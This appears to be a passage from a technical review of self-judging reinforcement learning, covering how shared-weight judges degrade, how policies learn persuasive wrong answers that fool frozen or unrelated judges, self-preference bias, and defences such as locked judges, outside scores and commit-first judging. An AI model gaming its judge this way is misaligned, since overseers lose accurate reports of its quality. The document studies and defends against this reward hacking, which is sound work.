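The decline appeared in all five runs, whose final AUCs ranged from 0.610 to 0.669. It also affected every kind of bad output, with a final AUC of 0.662 for noisy images, 0.653 for images that didn't match the prompt, and 0.585 for near misses. The judge had therefore become less able to tell good outputs from bad, since more generous scoring alone would have left its rankings and AUC unchanged.

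In a separate set of runs, one judge used a moving average of the adapters instead of their latest values. Its AUC fell by 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the fully shared judge and zero for the frozen one. Judges that followed the policy's weights more closely lost more ranking ability, which supports a causal link between training the policy and the judge's decline.

Ordinary policy training may have caused all of this damage, or a feedback loop may have made it worse. Once a shared judge starts to fail, it rewards different images, and training on those images changes the judge again. The frozen condition trained the same adapters without this loop. Scoring the 300 pairs with the adapters from that condition would show how much damage policy training causes on its own, but the paper doesn't report this.

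### How much of the loss came from sharing

The policy lost 7.6 points on GenEval even when it was trained with a frozen semantic judge, so most of the measured harm doesn't require the judge to change. Subtracting this loss from the loss in the shared condition gives a rough estimate of how much harm sharing one network added.

| Measure | Loss, shared | Loss, frozen | Added by sharing | Share of total |
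|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 9.4 | 7.6 | 1.8 | 19% |
| DPG-Bench | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 23% |
| Outside image scorers | 1.19 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 51% |

The last row comes from the separate set of runs and averages the standardized scores of three models trained to predict which images people prefer. Sharing accounts for about a fifth of the loss on the benchmarks and about half on this measure. The share may well depend on what the scorers measure, so no single percentage describes the harm from changing the judge.

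The benchmark figures are also less certain. Chen and Pan don't give standard errors for these four conditions, but similar runs had standard errors of about 1 point on GenEval and 0.4 on DPG-Bench. If the shared and frozen conditions varied that much, and independently of each other, the differences of 1.8 points on GenEval and 0.9 on DPG-Bench could be due to chance. Both conditions used the same prompts for each seed, which may have made the comparison more precise.

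The outside scores give much clearer evidence. Across seeds, they fell by 1.14 to 1.28 in the shared condition and by 0.51 to 0.61 in the frozen one. In the main experiment, the researchers measured how far the self-reward and the outside score had separated by subtracting the change in the outside score from the change in the self-reward. This gap was larger in all five shared runs than in any of the five frozen runs. If sharing had no effect, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 252.

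Human ratings showed the same pattern. Three people compared images for 100 prompts without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they judged the original model more faithful to the prompt than the frozen-judge model in 67.9% of comparisons, and more faithful than the shared-judge model in 74.1%. The 95% intervals overlap, and the raters never compared the two trained models directly. The raters saw no clear difference in visual quality. Most errors they identified involved actions, poses, spatial relations or the scene.

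The subtraction is valid only if exploitation did the same amount of harm in both conditions. That may not be true, because a judge that is getting worse gives the policy more errors to exploit. Some of the harm in the "added by sharing" column may therefore come from exploitation that became possible because training changed the judge.

### A frozen judge loses accuracy as the policy moves

The extra loss on GenEval looks small for a judge whose error rate nearly doubled. One likely reason is that the frozen judge also became bad at judging the images the policy was producing. Chen and Pan compared its rankings of current images with those of the outside scorers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The median correlation fell from 0.76 at the start to 0.18 at the end.

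The frozen judge kept its original ability on the fixed set of images, but training moved the policy towards images on which that ability was less useful. Chen and Pan call this staleness. Part of the fall in correlation may be statistical, because training favours images with high self-reward. If most images end up with similar scores, the correlation can drop even if the judge is just as accurate on each image.

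Refreshing the judge didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained three seeds for five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on the policy's latest images and froze it again. The labels for these updates were the judge's own verdicts, so there was no independent check on its mistakes. The correlation recovered to 0.50 after the first refresh but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round.

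A judge can stay accurate as the policy trains, at least in text. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a judge that had been adjusted beforehand so that its stated probabilities matched how often answers were correct. It then checked 25,600 policy answers from each run against an answer key. The adjusted judge's probabilities differed from actual accuracy by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for the same model without the adjustment. The adjusted judge's gap stayed flat over training, and its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

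This doesn't contradict the image generator result, because the two papers measure different things. A judge can estimate average accuracy correctly and still rank the answers to one question badly, and GRPO learns from the ranking. But the flat gap does show that a policy can change without its judge becoming steadily more generous.

### From images to text

The mechanism behind judge rewriting isn't specific to images, because the formula for the side effect applies to any judge that uses weights that are being trained. Scale-RAE's semantic judge is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Chen and Pan extend their account to image generators that produce one token at a time, but not to models that only write text, and they tested neither. Applying their result to text is therefore an inference. Their second model, Show-o2, lost 3.6 points on GenEval under a judge that they froze after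 250 steps. This result mainly supports exploitation, since the frozen judge could no longer change. Only the evidence from Scale-RAE isolates judge rewriting.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to text models. In Scale-RAE, the language component is trained to guide an image generator, which has little in common with answering "Yes" or "No" about an image. In a text model, both roles require understanding the same question, so a policy update may be more likely to help the judge. Scale-RAE also used only one prompt per training step, and the resulting noisy updates might disturb the judge more than updates from the larger batches common in language-model training.

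Whether the score is continuous or binary also matters. Scale-RAE's judge produces a continuous score, so two images almost never tie, and training continues even if the judge would answer "Yes" to all of them. A text judge that answers only "Yes" or "No" provides no training signal once it accepts everything, which limits the damage if the judge is uniformly lenient, but not if it makes arbitrary distinctions.

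The language-model experiments described earlier found smaller and less consistent changes. Training on answers barely changed the judge in Wu, Yuan and colleagues' control run, and it sometimes raised and sometimes lowered judging accuracy in Chen and colleagues' models. Judge rewriting helped in Huang and colleagues' caption experiment, where the judge improved although only the other two roles earned rewards.

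None of these experiments combined the three features that made the Scale-RAE result clear: a live self-judge as the only reward, a frozen copy for comparison, and a fixed set of answers to test both. Wu, Yuan and colleagues' control run updated its judge only four times, between rounds, which gave a feedback loop less chance to develop. Some developers prevent training from changing the judge by freezing it from the start, as *Grad2Reward* (2026) does to keep its feedback stable. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists a changing evaluator as one of three causes of drift in how models apply written scoring criteria. It proposes tracking how consistently the judge applies those criteria during training, but says researchers have not yet validated this measure.

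## How much of the damage would happen with a judge that never changes?

In the experiments that allow an estimate, most of the damage occurs even with a frozen judge. Chen and Pan's image generator lost about four-fifths as much benchmark accuracy with a frozen judge as with one that changed, and text policies have learned to fool frozen judges without answering any better. A judge copied from the policy could be especially easy to fool because it may make the same mistakes, but the evidence for this is mixed.

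### Why reward can rise without quality

Let $a$ be the share of the policy's answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is

$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

A frozen judge always gives a particular answer the same score, but $f$ can still rise because it is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently writes. Training can replace wrong answers that the judge rejects with ones that it accepts.

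Suppose a policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, and the judge accepts two. GRPO would learn nothing from these answers if they were scored with an answer key, but training on the judge's scores makes the two accepted errors more common.

Consistent errors do the most harm. If the judge accepted wrong answers at random, no kind of wrong answer would get more reward than another in the long run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable verifiers, finds that random errors mostly delay learning, while wrong acceptances that a policy can exploit make it plateau or collapse.

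The policy also has to stumble on one of the judge's errors before training can reinforce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested a judge that accepted any answer without the usual box around the final result. A policy seeded with unboxed answers began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 of them. Without the seeding, the policy wrote only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw.

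A judge copied from the policy could make consistent errors more likely. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, and spreads the other 15% over many different wrong answers. Suppose the judge checks an answer by solving the question once itself and accepts the answer if the two match. A copy of the model would accept the common mistake 45% of the time. Since that mistake makes up three-quarters of the wrong answers, the copy would accept about 34% of all wrong answers. An equally accurate judge that rarely made the same mistake would accept almost none of them.

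### An audit with a hidden answer key

Zhou measured exploitation in Qwen3 models with an answer key that played no part in training. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model answers 128 questions from GSM8K four times each, in the terse format that suppresses reasoning.
2. The same model scores every answer without seeing the correct one.
3. For each question, an accepted answer and a rejected one form a DPO pair.
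4. The model trains on these pairs.

The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's results on all 1,319 test questions, before training and after self-judged training, averaged over three seeds.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| True accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |

More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers. Training added the other 0.23.

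Zhou's frozen copy of the original judge also accepted wrong answers more often, so a more lenient judge can't fully explain that increase. With larger models, the share of wrong answers the frozen copy accepted rose from 44% to 93% at 8 billion parameters and from 60% to 89% at 14 billion. The newly accepted answers were well formed and shorter on average, but their arithmetic was wrong. The control run rewarded by the answer key raised accuracy by 0.03 without widening the gap, so DPO itself didn't cause the problem.

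But the frozen copy only marked the answers afterwards. The model chose the training pairs using its own verdicts, so changes in those verdicts could have helped steer the policy towards persuasive errors. A separate test rules this out because it involved no training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each coding problem and then select one using its own judgments. With a single program per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

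### How large can the gap get?

Subtracting accuracy from the pass rate gives

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t) \le 1-a,$$

because $f$ can't exceed 1 and the subtracted term can't be negative. The gap can therefore never be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou computed this limit from accuracy before training.

| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Limit | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
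| 4B, terse answers | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| 8B, terse answers | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 4B, chain of thought | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| 4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When the model could reason before answering (chain of thought), the gap was only 0.086, though this comes from a single seed and a different set of mathematics questions. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, so the gap was small because there were fewer wrong answers to accept, not because the judge had become hard to fool.

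Using the starting accuracy also assumes that training won't make the policy less accurate. This held in Zhou's runs, but in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), one policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02 while its judge came to accept practically every answer. The starting accuracy implied a gap of at most 0.67, but the gap reached about 0.98.

Exploitation also depends on chance. Zhou repeated the procedure with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five seeds, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 with no significant change in accuracy, and the share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two seeds showed no such rise, so a developer who ran this experiment only once could easily have concluded that self-judging was safe.

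### Does the judge's skill matter, or its lead over the policy?

Wang froze the judges throughout training, which rules out judge rewriting. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on GSM8K for 150 to 250 steps. The policies wrote out their solutions, so the results don't depend on Zhou's terse format. The judges were separate models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 families. Each judge saw a question and a solution, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, with two to four seeds each.

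To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang measured the fooled fraction,

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0},$$

where $f_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the judge now accepts every wrong answer.

The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but no combination improved average accuracy on new questions by more than 0.04. With an answer key as the reward, the larger policy gained 0.054. The smaller one gained 0.022, which is indistinguishable from zero, so we can infer little about the judges from its lack of progress. Many of the accepted errors were ordinary slips. In one, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

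The experiment compared two explanations for how long a policy takes to fool a judge. If the time depends on the judge's lead over the policy, a policy should take longer to fool a judge that is far more capable than itself. If it depends on the judge's own skill, the size of the lead shouldn't make much difference. Wang measured the lead by comparing the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy, both on a log-odds scale, and chose pairs of combinations for which the two explanations predict different results.

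| | 0.5B policy, 3B judge | 1.5B policy, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's lead | 2.40 | 1.49 |
| Judge's AUC before training | 0.844 | 0.873 |
| Steps until half fooled | 26 | 90 |
| Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The judge with the larger lead lasted less than a third as long, which contradicts the first explanation. A second pair was also evidence against it. Across all 12 combinations, the final fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). But these two correlations are not clearly different, and neither AUC nor lead clearly predicted how soon exploitation began.

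The evidence therefore favours choosing a better judge over one that is just much more capable than the policy. It doesn't cover the case that matters most for frontier models, where the policy is more capable than any available judge. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it solved the questions about as well as the policy did. The judges also gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, which probably made them easier to fool.

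### Errors that fool other judges

If a policy exploited only the quirks of its own weights, its errors shouldn't fool unrelated judges. Zhou had several other models grade the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers before and after training. The last column gives the results converted to Wang's measure.

| Judge | Accepted before | Accepted after | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% | 0.73 |
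| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.17 |

These figures come from one seed. The policy's own model was the easiest to fool, as expected if copies share mistakes. But Gemma, from a different developer, did worse than both larger Qwen models, so belonging to the same model family doesn't explain the pattern well. When Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all had to accept an answer, they still passed 55% of the wrong ones.

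Wang found that errors that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge hardly transferred to Llama-3.2-3B, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Errors that fooled the larger Qwen judges transferred better, with fractions of 0.07 to 0.36. This may be because a policy can fool a weak judge by exploiting flaws specific to it, but needs an answer that looks right to most models to fool a stronger one.

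Unrelated models often fail on the same questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges tended to give higher scores to models whose answers to multiple-choice questions were more similar to their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and a relationship remained after controlling for the scored model's accuracy. A judge with different weights is therefore less independent than it appears.

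Training against an unrelated judge didn't prevent exploitation either. When Zhou trained a Qwen policy on a Llama judge's verdicts, the final gap was 0.40, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for Qwen models that judged themselves. The gap could be smaller because Llama was a stricter judge to begin with.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers above equally good answers from other models. It could make self-judging worse, but it is hard to measure because a good model may score its own answers higher only because they are better.

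Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. All three tended to favour their own. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and found that the better a model was at this, the more it favoured its own work. Swapping the authorship labels reversed the GPT models' preferences on one of the two datasets. These results suggest that recognition causes self-preference, but the researchers note that the correlation doesn't prove it.

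Later work shows that much of the apparent bias is poor judging. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a judge would vote for its own answer when a competitor's was better. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. A judge that can't tell which answer is right should vote for the other model's inferior answer about as often as its own.

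Across 37,448 evaluations, this comparison removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. On a set of mathematics problems, for example, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33%, slightly less than it gave other models' wrong answers. Some larger models remained biased toward their own answers. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62%, about 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, though this result is based on only 50 questions.

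The same problem may explain a contrary finding about size. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured bias as the win rate a model gave itself minus the win rate three strong outside judges gave it, and found that small models were the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points against a much stronger opponent, while the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. But a model that picked winners at random would give itself half the wins, so if it deserved only 8%, it would appear to have a bias of 42 points without favouring itself.

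Even a real self-preference may not distort training, because a bonus that the judge gives equally to all of a policy's answers cancels out in GRPO and DPO. The bias matters if some answers get a larger bonus than others, for instance because their style is more familiar to the judge.

### Shared weights, shared data or familiar style?

Shared weights aren't necessary for this kind of bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B students on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge the students. For each pair of judges, they measured how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of both judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If a student's own judge gives it 60% and the other judge gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%.

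The average excess was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, although neither judge shared weights with its student. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The judges were poor at recognizing their students' writing, so the bias doesn't depend on explicit recognition.

Style accounts for part of it. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove differences in style reduced the excess for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. In *Beyond the Surface*, Llama-3.1-8B's bias similarly fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points when another model rewrote both competitors' answers in the same style.

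Familiarity may also explain why models favour answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge, so differences in answer quality couldn't produce the bias. No model judged its own answers, but a model family still received 6.7 points more support from a judge in the same family than from the others. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues caution that the reduction doesn't establish a cause.

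The opposite test keeps the model the same and removes its writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then rated one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. Each model still had recognizable habits, since a simple classifier could identify the chooser about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

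Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. After controlling for the quality of the selections, they found that the other eight rated their own selections only 0.003 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale. Self-preference was also not significant when all ten judges were included. By contrast, labeling a selection as the judge's own instead of another model's raised its average score by about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. Having the same weights was therefore not enough to produce self-preference, at least in this unusual task.

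Together, these results suggest that a judge favours certain authors more because of familiar style and shared training data than because of shared weights. They don't cover mistakes unrelated to authorship, which a policy in training can also exploit.

### Testing for shared mistakes

An experimenter could test whether a common origin makes a judge easier to exploit by training the same policy separately against a frozen copy of itself and an unrelated frozen judge. Before training, the two judges should be equally accurate and accept the same number of wrong answers. If the copy accepts more wrong answers after training, shared mistakes are a likely reason. Two more judges would help show where those mistakes come from: one with the policy's original weights but different later training, and one with different original weights but the same training data.

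None of the studies described here ran this full comparison, but Wang's results allow part of it. With the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the judges fall into two groups that were closely matched before training.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 0.83 |
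| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 0.99 |
| | | | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 0.85 |

In both groups, the judge from the policy's own family was easier to fool than Llama and about as easy to fool as OLMo-2. If coming from the same family had a large effect, the Qwen judges should have been easier to fool than both. However, the judges also differ in size, and none was an exact copy of the policy, so shared mistakes could still have a smaller effect.

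## Which design choices protect the two roles from each other?

Gradient conflict, judge rewriting and exploitation need different remedies. The largest measured gains came from adding information from outside the model or changing how the judge reaches its verdict, not from adjusting how the two roles share weights.

PCGrad, separate adapters and alternating training phases all aim to reduce gradient conflict, but their gains were small, uncertain or no better than those from a well-tuned weighted sum of the losses. Tuning the loss weights is therefore a sensible first step. It is also unclear whether answering and judging produce conflicting gradients at all.

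### Correcting a judge that keeps changing

Dash and colleagues let the judge share the policy's weights throughout training and tried to correct it as it changed. Their method, Soft-SVeRL, maximizes

$$J = J_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{part}}.$$

All three terms update the same weights. $J_{\text{gen}}$ trains the model to answer, $J_{\text{ver}}$ trains it to judge accurately, and $J_{\text{part}}$ measures how often it outputs "Yes" when judging failed answers. The coefficients $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ weight the last two terms.

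To compute the answering term, the model judges each answer several times on every checklist item, and an item passes if at least 75% of the votes are "Yes". An answer that passes every item earns a reward of 1. Any other answer earns partial credit in proportion to the share of items it passed.

Repeated votes reduce random errors but not consistent ones. To reach the threshold, an item needs three "Yes" votes out of three, or at least six out of eight. If the votes are independent and the judge has a 30% chance of wrongly saying "Yes" each time, the item passes 2.7% of the time with three votes and 1.1% with eight. If that chance is 80%, the item passes 51% of the time with three votes and 80% with eight. The consistency penalties used in some self-rewarding training have a similar limitation, because a judge can be consistently wrong.

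Separate judging benchmarks also suggest that voting helps modestly. DeepSeek used voting when its V3 model gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that six votes raised the model's RewardBench score from 87.0 to 89.6. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), 32 votes raised another judge's score on a test of recognizing correct answers only from 59.8 to 60.4, while giving the judge a reference answer raised its score to 91.6.

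The judging term adds rewards for matching labels on two kinds of examples. Gold examples come from a fixed collection of answers with known labels for each checklist item. Replayed examples are the policy's recent answers, labelled by the model's own votes. An item is labelled a pass if at least 75% of votes are "Yes" and a fail if at most 37.5% are. Otherwise, it gets no label.

Gold examples give the judge an independent standard, and replayed ones give it practice on the kinds of answers it currently scores. But the replayed labels can't correct a consistent mistake. If seven of eight votes wrongly accept an item, it gets the label "pass", and training on that label reinforces the error. Only the gold examples and the penalty on "Yes" votes can counteract it.

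If an answer fails any item, the penalty lowers the probability of "Yes" on each of that answer's items that received at least one "Yes" vote. It needs no extra judging because it reuses the votes from the answering term. However, if an answer meets four of five items and the judge correctly rejects the fifth, the penalty also discourages the four correct "Yes" verdicts. This may be why a weaker penalty worked better.

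The table shows scores on IFEval.

| Training | Steps | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.89 |
| Gold labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.5 | 100 | 74.77 |
| Gold labels, three votes, penalty weight 0.1 | 100 | 75.56 |
| Gold and replayed labels, three votes | 100 | 76.27 |
| Gold and replayed labels, eight votes | 100 | 77.02 |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter judge | 500 | 84.20 |
| Separate 120-billion-parameter judge | 500 | 85.00 |

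Each change to the self-judging method added less than a point (four or five of IFEval's 541 prompts), so any one gain could be chance. The separate judges had five times as many training steps, but this doesn't explain most of their lead, since the smaller one had already reached 82.41% after 200 steps.

These runs also leave open whether the safeguards prevent collapse. The unprotected model fell to 55.1% by step 400, but the protected versions trained for only 100 steps. All the protected versions used gold labels and the penalty, so the results don't show whether both are necessary.

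The method requires labelled judgments and a lot of computation. With eight answers per prompt, six checklist items and eight votes on each item, the model makes 384 judgments for each prompt, compared with 48 for a separate judge that votes once.

### Locking the judge

A simpler way to keep policy training from changing the judge is to save a copy of the judge and use it for all later scoring. Chen and Pan let their image generator's judge share the policy's weights for 250 steps, then froze the judge while the policy kept training. They waited because a judge frozen from the start soon became less accurate on the policy's new images. Freezing removed 89% of the effect they attributed to shared weights. The frozen copy takes little memory because it differs from the live judge only in its adapters.

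Locking the judge doesn't prevent the policy from exploiting it. With a locked judge and no outside scores, Scale-RAE's GenEval score still fell 4.6 points, from 49.5 to 44.9, compared with 7.6 points when the judge was frozen from the start.

Penalizing the policy for moving away from the original model didn't solve this problem either, at any of the strengths Chen and Pan tried. When the penalty was weak enough for the policy to learn, outside scores still fell by about three times the limit the researchers had set. Stronger penalties suppressed learning. A likely reason is that the original model might plausibly have produced the images that fooled the judge, so the policy could find them without moving far.

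Refreshing a frozen judge between rounds didn't keep it accurate, because the judge supplied its own labels. Suppose the prompt asks for a white truck and the judge wrongly gives a high score to a white van. The policy learns to draw vans. The refresh then trains the judge on these images, using its own high scores as labels, which reinforces the mistake. The training data now includes the policy's current images, but nothing in it shows that any of them are wrong. This would explain why each refresh helped less than the one before.

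### Adding a few outside scores

Chen and Pan then combined the locked judge with occasional scores from three separate image-scoring models. At each training step:

1. The policy makes 12 images for a prompt, and the locked judge scores them all.
2. The live judge, which still shares the policy's changing weights, scores them too.
3. If the two judges have recently disagreed more than usual, the outside models score the three images that the live judge overrates most relative to the locked one.
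4. Those outside scores replace the locked judge's scores. They also update an estimate of how far the self-reward is off at each level of disagreement, which the method uses to correct the scores of the other images.

The method can cover 1/16 of the images by calling the outside models on one step in four and having them score three of the 12 images, or 1/32 by calling them on one step in eight. The live judge's drift does damage when that judge sets the reward, but here it serves as a warning signal. The signal can't reveal errors that both judges make, because subtracting one score from the other cancels them.

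The full method also adds different amounts of noise to copies of each image's internal representation, has the locked judge score each copy, and sums the scores. To score well, an image must match its prompt even when partly obscured, which is harder to achieve by exploiting a quirk of the judge.

The table gives GenEval and DPG-Bench scores for Scale-RAE and Show-o2, a stronger generator. The time per step is for Scale-RAE.

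| Source of reward | Images scored from outside | Scale-RAE | Show-o2 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 49.5 / 76.9 | 73.0 / 85.0 | – |
| Locked judge | None | 44.9 / 74.5 | 69.4 / 82.1 | 2.51 |
| Locked judge and outside scores | 1/16 | 54.4 / 78.3 | 75.5 / 85.5 | 2.64 |
| Same, with noisy copies | 1/16 | 58.5 / 80.5 | 78.0 / 86.2 | 2.88 |
| Full method | 1/32 | 57.5 / 80.1 | 77.4 / 86.1 | 2.72 |
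| Full method | 1/16 | 60.2 / 81.3 | 79.2 / 86.5 | 2.91 |
| Three outside scorers only | All | 51.5 / 77.8 | 74.3 / 85.2 | 7.43 |
| Outside vision-language model only | All | 56.0 / 79.0 | 76.8 / 85.9 | 10.38 |

Outside scores provided most of the benefit. On Scale-RAE, they raised GenEval by 9.5 points over the locked judge alone. The noisy copies added another 4.1 points, and choosing when and where to use the outside scores added 1.7.

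At 1/16 coverage, the full method clearly beat the outside vision-language model on both benchmarks and with both generators. At 1/32, it led by only 0.2 to 1.5 points. Chen and Pan show that the method was "non-inferior" at this level, but this is a weak guarantee because their test allowed a shortfall of up to 5.55 GenEval points on Scale-RAE.

The vision-language model saw only finished images, so the comparison mixes the effect of self-judging with the effect of the noisy copies. Without those copies, the locked judge with outside scores did slightly worse than the vision-language model, but each step took about a quarter of the time.

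Using the three outside scorers on every image worked much worse than using them on one image in 16. The scores they gave rose four times as much as under the full method, but GenEval barely improved, so the policy had probably exploited the scorers. The scorers partly reward what people like in an image, while the locked judge checks whether the image matches the prompt. Exploiting both at once may be harder than exploiting either alone.

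A text model could use a locked judge and occasional outside labels in the same way, but it would need a substitute for the noisy copies.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou reduced exploitation without outside scores by making the judge solve the problem before judging the proposed answer. The test used 128 questions and wrong answers from a Qwen3-4B policy that had trained on its own verdicts. The judge accepted 71.9% of these answers when told to recompute the result and reject the answer if unsure, but 1.2% when it had to write "My answer:" and its own result before making any comparison. The judge was the same model and could see the proposed answer both times.

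The reason is that a judge with its own independent answer accepts a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake. If it requires an exact match,

$$\text{false acceptance rate} \le 1 - \text{judge's accuracy when solving}.$$

Both rates apply to the questions the policy got wrong. The judge solved about 93% of the problems, so an independent judge should have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. The judge that Zhou told to recompute accepted ten times as many, which suggests that seeing the proposed answer influenced its calculation.

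Hiding the policy's answer from the judge guarantees this independence. On all 1,319 test questions, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones, both before and after self-judged training. Zhou then used this judge's verdicts as the training reward, and across three seeds the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The method prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly the same.

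Adding more ordinary judges had the opposite effect. Zhou trained a policy to satisfy judges from three model families at once, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

Committing to an answer first works only under certain conditions:

- **The judge has to be able to solve the problem.** When judges chose among 16 programs, committing first reduced the gap between their pass rate and the share that worked from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.
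- **Answers need to be easy to compare.** Two correct numbers match exactly, but two good essays, proofs or pieces of advice usually don't.
- **The judge and policy need to make different mistakes.** Otherwise the judge may reach the same wrong answer independently.

Zhou's experiment was also unusually favourable because only the judge could reason. The judge solved 93% of the problems, while the terse answer format kept the policy's accuracy near 20%. In ordinary training the policy would reason too, so a judge with the same weights would have little or no advantage over it.

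If the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, the model would then be checking its answers against its own solution, so the reward would favour whichever answer it gives most often, right or wrong. This resembles the majority-vote reward in Ding's experiments, which could lead to collapse. Zhou's method is therefore most useful when the judge can put more effort into a problem than the policy does, or has better tools.

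The extra computation is moderate. A judge that doesn't see the proposed answer can solve each question once and reuse its solution for every answer to that question, while one that sees the proposed answer before committing to its own has to solve the question again each time.

### Using the judge for feedback instead of reward

A judge's errors do less damage if the judge only suggests improvements and an answer key supplies the reward. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems. The model writes a solution, and a verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong so that the model can revise it, for up to 20 rounds.

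In one study, researchers first trained the verifier to find mistakes. Its teacher was a copy of the model that could see a reference solution, and the verifier learned to give the same feedback without seeing the reference. With this verifier, the untrained solver's final success rate was up to twice as high as with an untrained verifier.

They then froze the verifier and trained the solver inside the revision loop, rewarding correct final answers. The table compares this with two alternatives. All three versions started from a solver that ordinary training had stopped improving.

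| Further training of the solver | First attempt correct (%) | Correct after 20 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| With its own feedback | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| With feedback from the trained, frozen verifier | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Feedback from the model itself achieved about 80% of the first-attempt gain and 70% of the gain after 20 rounds, so sharing weights evidently did little damage here. Bad feedback can waste a revision, but it can't make a wrong answer earn a reward, because the reward depends on an answer key. Many of the tasks for which developers want self-judging have no answer key and so lack this protection.

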